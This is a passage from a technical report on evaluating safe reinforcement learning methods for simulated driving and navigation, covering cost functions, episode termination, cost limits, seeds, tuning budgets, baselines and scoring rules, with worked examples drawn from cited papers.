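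The graded cost is 1 − xₜ/r for each step in a hazard and 1 for each step of contact. It averages 0.5 over Car A's steps in the hazard and 0.15 over Car B's. The severity weights are 1 for entering a hazard, 5 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a person.

| Cost function | Car A | Car B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, per step | 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 | 40 | Car A |
| Per event | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 | Car A |
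| Graded, per step | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 | 6 | Car B |
| Per event, weighted by severity | 1 + 5 + 100 = 106 | 4 | Car B |

With an indicator cost and a limit of 25, the car that hit a pedestrian passes even though the car that touched nothing fails. Weighting the costs by severity reverses this, so only the car that touched nothing passes.

The graded cost also ranks Car B first, but mainly because Car B just clipped the hazards. Even without the pedestrian collision, Car A's cost would be 9, compared with 6 for Car B. The graded cost would therefore be a poor choice for a study about people. Separate limits would work better. For example, Car B meets a limit of 50 steps in hazards and no contact with people, and Car A doesn't.

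### Ending the episode at a collision

Whether a collision ends the episode affects the episode cost even if the car drives the same way. Suppose a collision starts with probability p on each step, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each step of contact has a cost of 1. If the episode continues after a collision and contact lasts ten steps, the average episode cost is about 1,000 × p × 10.

If the first collision ends the episode, the cost can't exceed 1. The average cost is the chance of at least one collision, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the average episode length is that chance divided by p.

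| Chance of a collision per step | Average cost if the car drives on | Average cost if the episode ends | Average length if the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2 | 0.18 | 906 steps |
| 0.2% | 20 | 0.86 | 432 steps |
| 2% | 200 | 1.00 | 50 steps |

The worst driver is 100 times as dangerous as the best. Its cost is also 100 times as high if the episode continues after a collision, but only about 5.5 times as high if a collision ends the episode, because it crashes early and has little time to add more cost.

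A limit of 25 has no effect under the second rule, because every policy meets it. A limit of 0.1 means that at most one episode in ten ends in a collision, which is a sensible requirement. If cars drive on after a collision, the same limit allows one ten-step collision per hundred episodes. Researchers who copy a limit from another paper therefore have to copy its termination rule too.

An agent can also learn to end an episode on purpose if termination prevents further costs. In SafeMetaDriveEnv, the car drives on after a collision, but leaving the road ends the episode with a reward of −5 and a cost of 1. Suppose a researcher sets the crash penalties in the reward to zero, and λ is 2. Each step of scraping along a barrier then counts as −2, while driving off the road counts as −7 once. If at least four more steps of contact are expected, with little reward afterwards, driving off the road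 gives the better return.

Something similar may have happened in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested several methods in MetaDrive with a cost of 1 for a collision or for leaving the lane. One was Exact Penalty Optimization, which applies a fixed penalty to predicted future cost. In a sharp left turn, its average cost was 0.58, compared with 3.70 for ordinary PPO. But it reached the destination in only 52% of episodes, compared with 100% for PPO, a difference that a comparison of costs alone would have hidden. Hu and colleagues explain that the car often left the lane to avoid hitting other vehicles.

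### What a limit of 25 allows

A cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is reasonable for hazards in Safety Gym. It allows unsafe events on 2.5% of steps, which is slightly less than one 30-step hazard crossing per episode. A car can therefore stray over a hazard's edge occasionally without exceeding the limit, but it can't regularly take the shortest route through hazards.

A cost limit of 25 is far too high for collisions with people. In MetaDrive, 1,000 steps are 100 seconds of driving. If each collision lasts five steps, the car can hit five people in that time without exceeding the limit.

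A defensible limit for such collisions is extremely small. One collision per 1,000 hours of driving is one in 36,000 of these episodes, or a limit of about 0.00003 collisions per episode. If a car has no collisions in n episodes, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is roughly 3/n, so a study would need about 108,000 collision-free episodes to show that the car meets this limit. Running them would take 100 hours at MetaDrive's top speed of 300 frames per second, with one step per frame. A test of 100 episodes can only show that the rate is below about 3%.

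Limits can also be too high to constrain the agent. Tomilin and colleagues used a limit of 25 throughout their main experiments, but on the easiest level of two walking tasks, ordinary PPO's final cost was already below it, so constrained methods could differ only in return. A limit has to be below an unconstrained agent's cost to test anything, so it helps to train such an agent before setting the limit.

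### Tightening and loosening the limit

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted their cost to the limit in every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

The yard example from the start of this report shows why we should expect this. Standing still had a return of 0 and a cost of 0, the detour had a return of 14 and a cost of 20, and driving straight through the hazards had a return of 20 and a cost of 60. The best policy for each limit mixes two of these behaviours.

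| Limit | Best mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Detour 3/4 of the time, otherwise standing still | 10.5 |
| 25 | Detour 7/8 of the time, otherwise straight through | 14.75 |
| 35 | Detour 5/8 of the time, otherwise straight through | 16.25 |

Tightening the limit by 10 lowers return by 4.25, while loosening it by 10 raises return by only 1.5. The agent uses the permitted cost first where it adds the most return, so each further unit of cost adds the same or less. This holds for the best possible policies in any constrained problem that allows mixtures of policies. In the CRAX experiment, a trained neural network followed the same pattern, at least with one method and on tasks without a car.

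A small difference between cost limits matters more when the limits are strict, which is one reason to compare methods at several limits. A method that does well at a limit of 35 may have found only the easy ways to reduce cost, and its return could collapse at a limit of 15.

### Limits on more than the average

All the limits so far apply to the average episode cost. Let C be the cost of one episode. Researchers also use stricter or differently shaped constraints:

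- A chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, limits the share of episodes that go over d.
- A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) requires the average over the worst fraction α of episodes to be at most d.
- A per-step constraint, E[cₜ | sₜ] ≤ ε at every step, limits the expected cost in each state sₜ that the car reaches.
- A zero-cost goal requires C = 0 in every episode.

Suppose a steady car has a cost of 20 in every episode. An erratic car has a cost of 5 in 95% of episodes and 255 in the other 5%, perhaps because it sometimes gets stuck against an obstacle.

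| Constraint | Steady car | Erratic car |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 25 | 20, passes | 17.5, passes |
| At most 10% of episodes over 25 | 0%, passes | 5%, passes |
| At most 1% of episodes over 25 | 0%, passes | 5%, fails |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 25 | 20, passes | 130, fails |
| Cost of 0 in every episode | Fails | Fails |

The erratic car is the safer of the two by average cost. The 10% chance constraint doesn't rule it out either, and still wouldn't if its bad episodes had twice the cost, because a chance constraint only counts the episodes over the limit. CVaR also takes into account how high the costs of those episodes are.

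Constraints on the tail are difficult because they depend on little data. In a batch of 30 episodes, the worst 10% is three episodes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to the costs above the average and uses older episodes to get more data. Its method, EVO, then uses the curve to set a margin and requires the average cost plus this margin to be at most d. For example, a policy with an average cost of 15 and a margin of 10 would just meet a limit of 25.

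In Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks run with six seeds, EVO brought its cost below the limit of 25 and kept it there, while earning a return similar to CPO's. An earlier CVaR method, which assumes that episode costs follow a bell curve, exceeded the limit in Car Circle. Gao and colleagues describe EVO as having zero constraint violations, meaning that the measured cost stayed under 25, so the car could still enter hazards. Other researchers use almost the same phrase for a car that never does anything unsafe.

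Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aim for that stricter goal in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*. They argue that limits on an episode's total cost suit things like energy use, but that avoiding accidents requires a constraint at every step. They say that setting d close to 0 tends to fail because the agent either stops improving or still has some cost. Over thousands of steps there are many chances to go wrong, and the total gives little indication of which action caused the cost. If a car has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe at each step, only 37% of its 1,000-step episodes are free of cost. For 99% of them to be free of cost, the chance per step has to be about 0.001%.

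Setting d = 0 causes another problem with the multiplier. Its update adds η(J_C − d), and since cost is never negative, λ can only rise or stay the same. The large penalty built up early in training, when the car drives badly, therefore remains even after the car has learned to drive safely. With a small positive limit, λ can fall again once J_C drops below d.

A per-step limit can act too late for a car with momentum, so Zhang and colleagues instead limit the predicted discounted cost from each state onwards to 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a certain collision 100 steps ahead adds at least 0.37 to that prediction, so the car has to act well before the collision becomes unavoidable. However, the constraint depends on the accuracy of the prediction, which the agent has to learn to make from experience.

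Hu and colleagues limit the average cost and also use a separate network to predict whether the next five steps will stay safe. Each constraint has its own multiplier. On unseen MetaDrive roads, the car reached its destination in 91% of episodes at an average cost of 1.31, compared with 63% and 2.56 for PPO-Lagrangian. At MetaDrive's default step length, five steps last only half a second, so the prediction may help the car swerve but comes too late for it to stop from 36 km/h. The paper's table of settings omits the limit on average cost, which is needed to reproduce the result.

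### Costs that look ahead

Another way to make the car act early is to build the future into the cost itself. A simple version would give a cost of 1 whenever the gap to the obstacle ahead is shorter than the stopping distance:

cₜ = 1 if gapₜ < vₜ² / (2a), and 0 otherwise

where a is the strongest braking the car can manage. A car that needs 10 metres to stop would already incur a cost 8 metres from a stationary lorry, whereas a collision cost would still be 0.

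Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, developed a much more complete version for swerving on slippery roads. They start with two measures, both negative when the car is safe and positive when it isn't. One is based on the gap or overlap between the car and an obstacle, treated as rectangles. The other measures how close the car is to losing stability. After scaling them to comparable sizes, they combine them as

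h = (1/κ) log(exp(κh_obstacle) + exp(κh_stability))

which is a smooth version of taking the larger of the two, with κ controlling the smoothness. It errs on the side of caution, since it is always slightly above the larger value, by at most (log 2)/κ.

This only describes the present moment. Reachability analysis determines whether any sequence of steering and braking could keep h at or below zero for some time, even with the worst disturbances. Calculating this exactly is too slow for a realistic car, so Jiang and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from recordings of a real vehicle driven at its limits. The estimate becomes a continuous cost, and a PID Lagrangian method trains the policy to keep that cost low.

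In simulation and with a real vehicle, the trained policy reached its goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins. The larger margins are weaker evidence than the higher success rate, because they are based on the same safety measure as the training cost. Any method trained on a custom cost will probably score well on that cost, so a comparison should also count each method's collisions.

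Sensible limits are also harder to choose for forward-looking costs. An average reachability value of 0.2 is harder to picture than an average of 25 unsafe steps, so the designer has to find out by experiment how many collisions each limit leads to.

### Costs learned from feedback

Some unsafe behaviour, such as aggressive overtaking, is easier to recognise than to define. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, therefore learn the cost from labels. Their method works as follows:

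1. The agent drives several episodes with its current policy.
2. An evaluator looks at those that contain enough unfamiliar states, and labels each segment of an episode unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
3. Every step gets the label of its segment, and a network learns to predict the label from the car's state and action.
4. The cost is 1 wherever the network considers "unsafe" the more likely label, and 0 elsewhere.
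5. PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy with this cost, and the process starts again.

Long segments save the evaluator time but make the learned cost too high. Suppose a car often passes a bend just before entering a hazard. If 60% of the segments containing the bend are unsafe, the network learns to treat the bend itself as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with correct labels covering every state, the ideal solution can overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it. A policy that meets the limit on the learned cost then also meets it on the true cost, but it may be more cautious than necessary. Performance in Car Circle improved when the limit was raised to compensate, but the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate.

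For the Goal and Push tasks, Chirra and colleagues had to use single-step segments because the car touches small obstacles so briefly. A 1,000-step episode then needs 1,000 labels, which would be a lot of work for a person. They instead used a script to generate the labels from the simulator's true cost, so the labels contained none of the mistakes or disagreements that people would introduce.

With these perfect labels, the method did well. In Car Goal, with a cost limit of 40, it averaged a return of 24.3 and a cost of 41.3. PPO-Lagrangian, trained with the true cost, had a return of 27.4 and a cost of 41.7 in its best run, so both methods slightly exceeded the limit. In Car Push, with a limit of 35, the learned cost led to about half the return of the true cost, 1.5 against 3.1. Both comparisons put the learned cost at a disadvantage because its results are averages over six seeds, while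 those for the true cost come from the best single run.

Chirra and colleagues also learned a cost with the Point robot and reused it to train the four-legged Doggo on the same task without new labels. In the Goal task, Doggo had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41 when it trained with the true cost. This gives some support to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs are easy to reuse, although they meant reuse on a new task, not a new robot. The transfer worked because the network had learned only from readings of the surroundings, such as lidar, and not from the robot's own movements. A cost that depends on speed or braking distance would be harder to transfer, since what is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for another.

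## Running methods under the same conditions

Even with the same cost function and limit, one method might train for ten times as long as another, get better sensor readings, or start with settings that someone spent weeks tuning. To compare the methods themselves, researchers have to fix everything else, preferably in this order, because earlier choices affect later ones:

1. Environment version and settings. Every method should run in the same installed simulator, with the same time step, episode length, termination rule and cost function. Otherwise the scores come from different tasks. Warning signs are baseline scores copied from an earlier paper and a mix of Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium task names.
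2. Observations. Extra inputs, such as the speed of moving obstacles, can make the task easier for one method. Readers can compare the size of each method's input with the environment's default.
3. Cost limit. A method with a looser limit can earn more return without being any better. The clearest sign is that the methods' final costs settle at different levels.
4. Interaction budget, the number of steps each method may take in the simulator. A method that stops early may not have finished learning. Look for learning curves that end at different points or are still rising at the end.
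5. Tuning budget, the number of training runs that go into choosing settings. A neglected baseline makes a new method look good. Be suspicious if researchers chose their own method's settings task by task but left the baselines at their defaults.
6. Seeds. Each method needs the same number, chosen before anyone sees the results. With too few, luck can decide the ranking. Readers should look for the number of runs behind each average and for any mention of discarded runs.
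7. Test layouts. The final policies should all drive in the same list of layouts, and none of them should have met these layouts in training or tuning. Otherwise one policy may get easier yards or remember a route. If the paper doesn't give the environment seeds for its tests, the code might.

Giving every method the same cost limit can take a calculation, because some methods compare the limit with a discounted sum. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, convert an episode limit d into a discounted limit

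d′ = d (1 − γᵀ) / (T (1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode. The formula assumes that costs are equally likely at every step, so it is less accurate for a car that has most of its accidents early on.

Papers can also be unclear about the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives the limit for its walking-speed tasks as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix.

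### A time step 2.5 times as long

Li, Kooij and Spaan tested their method, COX-Q, on five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, including both levels of Car Button. They made the simulation step 2.5 times as long to speed up learning. Episodes lasted 400 steps instead of the usual 1,000, and the cost limit was 10.

They took the longer step from two earlier studies. One is *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the CAL method. The instructions in its code repository, *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), refer to the environment that Liu, Cen and colleagues built in 2022 for their CVPO method. Liu, Cen and colleagues explain that they lengthened the step and shortened the episodes so that the agent could finish tasks in fewer steps, but they don't give the factor of 2.5. According to a copy of their code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, fixed-length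 episodes also keep the cost estimates stable.

The table shows how the longer step affects the car from the Car Goal example, which travels 0.02 metres per original step and crosses a hazard 0.6 metres wide.

| | Original step | Longer step, limit of 10 | Longer step, limit still 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per step | 0.02 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Furthest the car can drive | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
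| Cost of one crossing | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Crossings allowed per episode | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

The car spends the same simulated time in the hazard in all three columns, since 12 long steps last as long as 30 short ones. The cost falls only because the simulator checks less often. A limit of 10 in 400 steps matches 25 in 1,000 because both allow unsafe events on 2.5% of steps. Keeping the limit at 25 with the longer step would let the car cross two hazards per episode.

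Li, Kooij and Spaan also set γ to 0.975, which is almost exactly 0.99 to the power of 2.5. This discounts future costs at almost the same rate per simulated second as γ = 0.99 with the original step. CVPO and CAL kept γ at 0.99 with the longer step, so they discount the future more slowly per simulated second.

Some effects of the longer step don't cancel out. The car travels 5 centimetres between decisions instead of 2, so it has less control near the edge of a hazard. The cost recorded for a brief contact also becomes noisier. Touching a vase for three original steps uses 12% of a limit of 25, but with the longer step the same contact counts as one or two steps, which is 10% or 20% of a limit of 10. In the Button tasks, the buttons incur no costs for 10 steps after a correct press. Unless someone shortens this pause too, the car can drive 50 centimetres during it instead of 20. Learning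 also looks faster on a graph that counts steps, because a million longer steps contain as much driving as 2.5 million original ones.

Wu, Tang and colleagues defend the modified environment on the grounds that every method in their comparison used it. This is a good defence of their ranking on those tasks, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with results from standard Safety Gym, and the ranking might differ there too. According to *cvpo safe rl*, the CVPO code repository, other versions of the environments may need further tuning.

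Liu, Cen and colleagues also kept the buttons and obstacles in the same places in every episode, because random layouts greatly increase training time and variance. This change probably matters more than the previous one, since a low cost in a fixed layout is weak evidence that an agent can avoid hazards in a new one.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes retuning CAL for Circle tasks with random layouts, because CAL's published navigation experiments used fixed layouts. The changes include raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 and letting the method learn how random its actions should be. But CAL's paper already gives a learning rate of 0.0003, and its public code already learns the amount of randomness, so the "published configuration" it started from must have been some other version of CAL. Publishing a complete configuration file for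 every method would avoid such confusion.

### Why three seeds can mislead

Two runs of the same method can end with very different policies because they start from different random networks and try different actions. To measure this variation in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the average.

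With two seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then narrowed slowly. For a method with an average return of 20, the interval would be 12 to 28 with three seeds and about 16 to 24 with five.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push and two of the walking tasks. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful.

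On Point Push and a robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. For example, suppose a method returns about 30 in 80% of its runs and gets stuck at 0 in the rest, so its true average is 24. There is a 51% chance that none of three runs gets stuck. If they return 29, 30 and 31, the usual formula gives an interval of 27.5 to 32.5, which looks precise but doesn't contain the true average. The formula uses only the spread among the runs it has, so the researcher can't tell from the interval that the failures were missed.

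Five seeds are a reasonable minimum and ten are better, especially for tasks in which some runs fail completely. Researchers should choose the number in advance, because adding seeds until a new method scores better favours that method. In Safety Gym, the seeds should be far apart, such as 0, 100,000 and 200,000, because neighbouring seeds produce nearly the same layouts.

Running more test episodes does not make up for training with too few seeds. Li, Kooij and Spaan used ten seeds for navigation but only one for their tests in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, because training took so long. They ran each trained policy through 2,000 episodes at an intersection and counted 12 collisions for COX-Q and 23 for CAL. That many episodes provide a lot of evidence about those two policies. But another training run of either method could have produced a better or worse driver, and we can't tell from one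 seed how much better or worse.

### One setting that changed the ranking

PPO has a clip setting that limits how much each update can change the probability of an action. With a clip of 0.3, there is no gain from moving the ratio of new to old probability outside 0.7 to 1.3. With a clip of 0.1, the range is 0.9 to 1.1. The clip is part of ordinary PPO and is unrelated to safety.

Tomilin and colleagues took their default clip of 0.3 from software tuned for training walking robots without constraints. They varied one setting at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The table shows the results on Point Push, where the cost limit was 25. P3O raises its penalty when the cost is too high, and FOCOPS limits each policy update without a clip.

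| Method | Return and cost, clip 0.3 | Return and cost, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3, 24.6 | 81.2, 24.9 |
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian | 31.4, 25.2 | 81.4, 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0, 25.3 | 82.1, 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3, 24.2 | No clip |

FOCOPS leads comfortably with the default setting, but the other three methods all overtake it with the smaller clip, at almost the same cost. Tuning one of FOCOPS's settings raised its return to 71.2 in longer runs, but it still trailed the others. Three seeds are few for Point Push, but such a large jump in three methods at once is unlikely to be due to chance.

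Most of the gap between FOCOPS and the other methods in the default results came from the clip, a setting those methods share with unconstrained PPO. Someone who saw only the default results might have concluded that FOCOPS handles constraints better. The clip mattered less on Point Goal, where lowering it raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 33.9 to 37.2, about level with FOCOPS.

A baseline's ordinary settings therefore need tuning as well as its safety settings. On Point Push, changing how fast PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier varied the return only between 23.7 and 39.4. A study that tuned only that setting would have missed the large improvement from tuning the ordinary ones.

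A fair tuning budget gives each method the same number of runs, for example 20 configurations with three seeds each. The researcher picks the configuration with the highest return among those that meet the limit, then trains it again with new seeds for the published result. Without new seeds, the published score is inflated by chance. If 20 configurations are equally good but their average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3, the best will look about 5.6 points better than it is. A baseline tested with only one configuration doesn't get this advantage.

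Wu, Tang and colleagues mostly used the default settings from the baselines' original code. CAL updated its networks 20 times per simulator step on most tasks, more often than the baselines did, so the researchers also tested all the off-policy methods with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step on two tasks. More updates raised the baselines' returns but didn't help them meet the cost limit. This check makes the comparison more convincing, though it covers only one of the settings that differed.

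When Li, Kooij and Spaan used CAL as a baseline, they reduced the ratio to 1 because a high ratio made CAL too cautious in tasks with infrequent costs. They point out that Wu, Tang and colleagues, who introduced CAL, had used 20 in tasks with more frequent cost signals. But Wu, Tang and colleagues also used 20 in Safety Gym's Button tasks, where costs are infrequent. Results at both ratios would have shown whether the change helped or hurt the baseline.

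### Budgets for methods that learn from different data

On-policy methods such as PPO learn from the current policy's most recent driving, then discard the data. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so they usually need less driving but more computing per step. Off-policy methods therefore tend to have an advantage when all methods get the same number of simulator steps, but giving them the same computing time can favour on-policy methods if the simulator is fast.

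Tomilin and colleagues ran both on-policy and off-policy methods for 500 million steps on four tasks and also controlled how often the off-policy methods reused their data. SAC, a common off-policy method, collected 2,048 steps at a time from parallel simulators, then made 32 updates with 1,024 stored steps each. It therefore used each step an average of 32 × 1,024 / 2,048 = 16 times, which is called the replay ratio. PPO, an on-policy method, made six passes over its data.

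Neither SAC nor PPO came out ahead overall. The Lagrangian version of SAC met the cost limit on all four tasks and earned more return than PPO-Lagrangian on two of them, but it was slower. On the robot-arm task, a run of ordinary SAC took 41 minutes, compared with 13 for PPO.

The replay ratio is easy to confuse with the number of updates per simulator step, but it also depends on the batch size. In their navigation tasks, Li, Kooij and Spaan made one update per step on a batch of 256 stored steps. COX-Q therefore used each step about 256 times, 16 times the replay ratio in CRAX. A paper should give both the number of updates per step and the batch size.

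The fairest approach is to report results both after the same number of steps for every method, which is needed to compare learning speed, and after each method has had time to level off, which is needed to compare the best policies the methods can find. Wu, Tang and colleagues gave the on-policy baselines 5 million steps, far more than CAL needed, to show how well they could eventually do. OmniSafe's *Case Study* trains on-policy methods for 10 million steps, so a comparison that stops them after 1 million may measure them before they have finished learning.

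Model-based methods learn to predict what the simulator will do, then practise on those predictions, which takes computing time but no simulator steps. Any driving needed to learn the model counts towards the method's simulator steps, as does trying out actions in a copy of the simulator. Steps that other methods use for preparation count too. A safety layer that first records 1,000 episodes of random driving in Car Goal has used a million steps, probably at a high cost, before its learning curve begins. Li, Kooij and Spaan left out model-based methods because they consider them fundamentally different. This is a reasonable way to limit a study, but it means the results can't show that COX-Q is better than those methods.

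Offline methods should all get the same recordings, the same filtering and a similar amount of computing. Testing them in the simulator also uses interaction that can easily go uncounted. A researcher who checks 50 saved versions of a policy, with 20 episodes each, has used 1,000 episodes to choose the best one. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is a million steps of interaction for a method that is meant to need none. Every method should get the same number of checks, and the final test should use different layouts from those checks.

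Online and offline methods can rarely have equal budgets. Each DSRL task has up to a million recorded driving steps, some from competent drivers, whereas an online agent starts out driving at random. Scores for online and offline methods can appear in the same table if it also shows the source and amount of each method's data.

### Demonstrations, vehicle models and extra sensors

A method that gets extra information may well be useful, but its advantage could come from the information rather than the algorithm. The best way to find out is to give a baseline the same information. This example uses invented returns for two methods that both meet the cost limit in a Button task.

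| Method | Standard lidar | Lidar plus gremlins' speeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 17 |
| New method | 13 | 18 |

A paper that tested the new method only with speeds and the baseline only without them would report an improvement from 12 to 18, but five of those six points come from the sensor. Researchers who can't fill in the whole table should at least describe the extra input and say whether a real car could measure it.

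A study that uses demonstrations should report how many there were, who or what produced them, and their average return and cost. If they came from an expert trained in the simulator, the study should also report how many steps that training took. A suitable baseline is a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations and then trained further with PPO-Lagrangian.

Some methods use equations that predict how the car will respond to steering and braking. If these are the simulator's own equations, the method has a perfect model, which nobody has for a real car. The study should report where the model came from and repeat the test with errors in it, for instance with the car's mass set 20% too low. It should also report what the model covers, because knowing where a pedestrian will go next is a much bigger advantage than knowing how the car brakes.

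### Which baselines to include

An unconstrained method such as PPO shows how much cost the agent incurs when nothing discourages it, and so whether the limit has any effect. Its reward must not include a crash penalty, which would make it a fixed-penalty method. PPO's return can be treated as the maximum possible only if PPO has learned the task well. In the second level of CRAX's Point Goal, PPO had a return of 30.0, while FOCOPS had 73.3 and stayed within the cost limit. The best unconstrained policy can't have a lower return than the best constrained one, so PPO must have been far from its best, which is a reason to tune it further.

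A fixed-penalty baseline needs to be run with several penalty weights. Tomilin and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout. On the first level of Point Goal, the agent was too cautious, with a cost of 10.2 against a limit of 25. On the first level of Point Push, its cost was 150.8. A single weight can therefore make this baseline look bad for opposite reasons on different tasks. It is fairer to try perhaps five to ten weights on each task, report the results for all of them, and compare the new method with the best baseline result that meets the limit.

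The most important baseline for a new constrained method is a well-tuned Lagrangian method, because it is simple and often hard to beat. It should share as much as possible with the new method. If the new method builds on SAC, for example, the baseline should be a Lagrangian version of SAC with networks of the same size. Liu, Cen and colleagues did this with three off-policy methods, using the PID version of the multiplier update. The multiplier also has to change much more slowly than the policy, as *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) notes for its off-policy baseline. Otherwise the penalty changes before the policy can respond to it.

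The last baseline is a policy that stays still, which needs no training. In Car Goal its return is 0, and its cost is also 0 because the simulator never starts the robot in a hazard. In tasks where other things move, its cost may be above 0, which gives a rough measure of the cost from objects or people running into the car.

Trained policies can end up close to this baseline. In the overtaking test that Li, Kooij and Spaan ran in SMARTS, a version of the ORAC method had 97 collisions in 2,000 episodes, slightly fewer than COX-Q's 99. But it also ran out of time in 887 episodes, while COX-Q never did.

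## Scoring safety and return together

Counting collisions alone would rank that version of ORAC above COX-Q. An agent that ignores every hazard often ranks first when only return is scored. A fair score therefore needs several numbers, and a rule chosen in advance for cases where they give different rankings.

### Return, episode cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues track the return, the episode cost and the cost rate in Safety Gym. The return and episode cost describe the policy at the end of training, and the cost rate covers the whole training run.

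Final return doesn't account for unsafe events that the reward leaves out. Final episode cost shows whether the finished policy meets the limit on average, but it doesn't count unsafe events during training. Final episode cost can also be low because the car hardly moves.

With a cost limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. Over the 10 million steps used for Car, this rate adds up to 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues count all costs, including those in episodes under the limit, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk.

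Cost rate has two weaknesses. First, a long run can obscure a bad start. Suppose a method has a cost rate of 0.10 for its first million steps and 0.01 after that. Its overall cost rate is 0.055 if training stops at 2 million steps and 0.019 if it stops at 10 million, although the early accidents are the same. Second, cost rate doesn't show whether cost oscillates between episodes. With 1,000-step episodes, a run with a cost of 25 in every episode and a run that alternates between 0 and 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025.

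The final return and cost also depend on how researchers measure them. During training, the policy usually samples actions from its probabilities, while many studies test it using only its most probable action. The two can give different costs, so every method needs to be tested the same way. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on industrial planning problems, checks each task for large gaps between training and test results. For methods that oscillate, averaging over the last few updates gives a steadier result. Ray and colleagues averaged the last five epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) for their reference values of return and cost.

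### Distance and collisions in driving tasks

Return depends on the length of the road, so driving studies should also report route completion and the number of collisions per episode and per kilometre.

Suppose two cars each attempt 100 routes of 500 metres. The first finishes all of them and has 20 collisions. The second stops after 50 metres every time and has 5 collisions.

| | Route completion | Collisions per episode | Collisions per kilometre |
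|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 100% | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Second car | 10% | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The second car has a quarter as many collisions per episode as the first, but 2.5 times as many per kilometre. The rate per kilometre should be total collisions divided by total distance. Averaging the rates of separate episodes would give far too much weight to short ones, since a car that crashes after 10 metres has a rate of 100 per kilometre. The rate is undefined for a car that never moves, which is one reason to report route completion too.

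In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added signals from a pretrained image-and-text model to PPO-Lagrangian, and fewer episodes exceeded the cost limit in MetaDrive's hardest setting. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that did very little. In Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, none of the policies completed even one stage of the route, so Tetteh and Fleming did not treat differences in cost as differences in safety.

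The CARLA leaderboard lists infractions per kilometre alongside its driving score. The overall score is the average of the route scores, not the product of the average route completion and the average penalty. For example, a car that completes one route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 50 on that route. If it covers 20% of a second route without an infraction, it scores 20 there, and its overall score is 35. Multiplying the average completion (60%) by the average penalty (0.75) would give 45.

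Publishing route completion next to the score also shows which entrants stop early, a tactic the CARLA team cited when it replaced the old scoring formula in March 2025.

### Ranking four methods by the Safety Gym rules

For runs with the same number of training steps, Ray and colleagues suggest two rules:

1. Every policy over the cost limit ranks below every policy that meets it.
2. Between two policies that meet the limit, one dominates if it has a higher return and no higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate and no lower return.

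To compare methods across tasks, they divide each result by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(ε, J_C(PPO) − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

where J_R is the final return, J_C is the final episode cost and ρ is the cost rate. As long as PPO exceeds the limit, it gets 1 on all three measures. Any policy within the limit has a violation of 0.

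The table applies the formulas to four invented methods in Car Goal, with a cost limit of 25. PPO has a return of 25, an episode cost of 65 and a cost rate of 0.065.

| Method | Return | Episode cost | Cost rate | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15 | 24 | 0.030 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Borderline | 19 | 27 | 0.032 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
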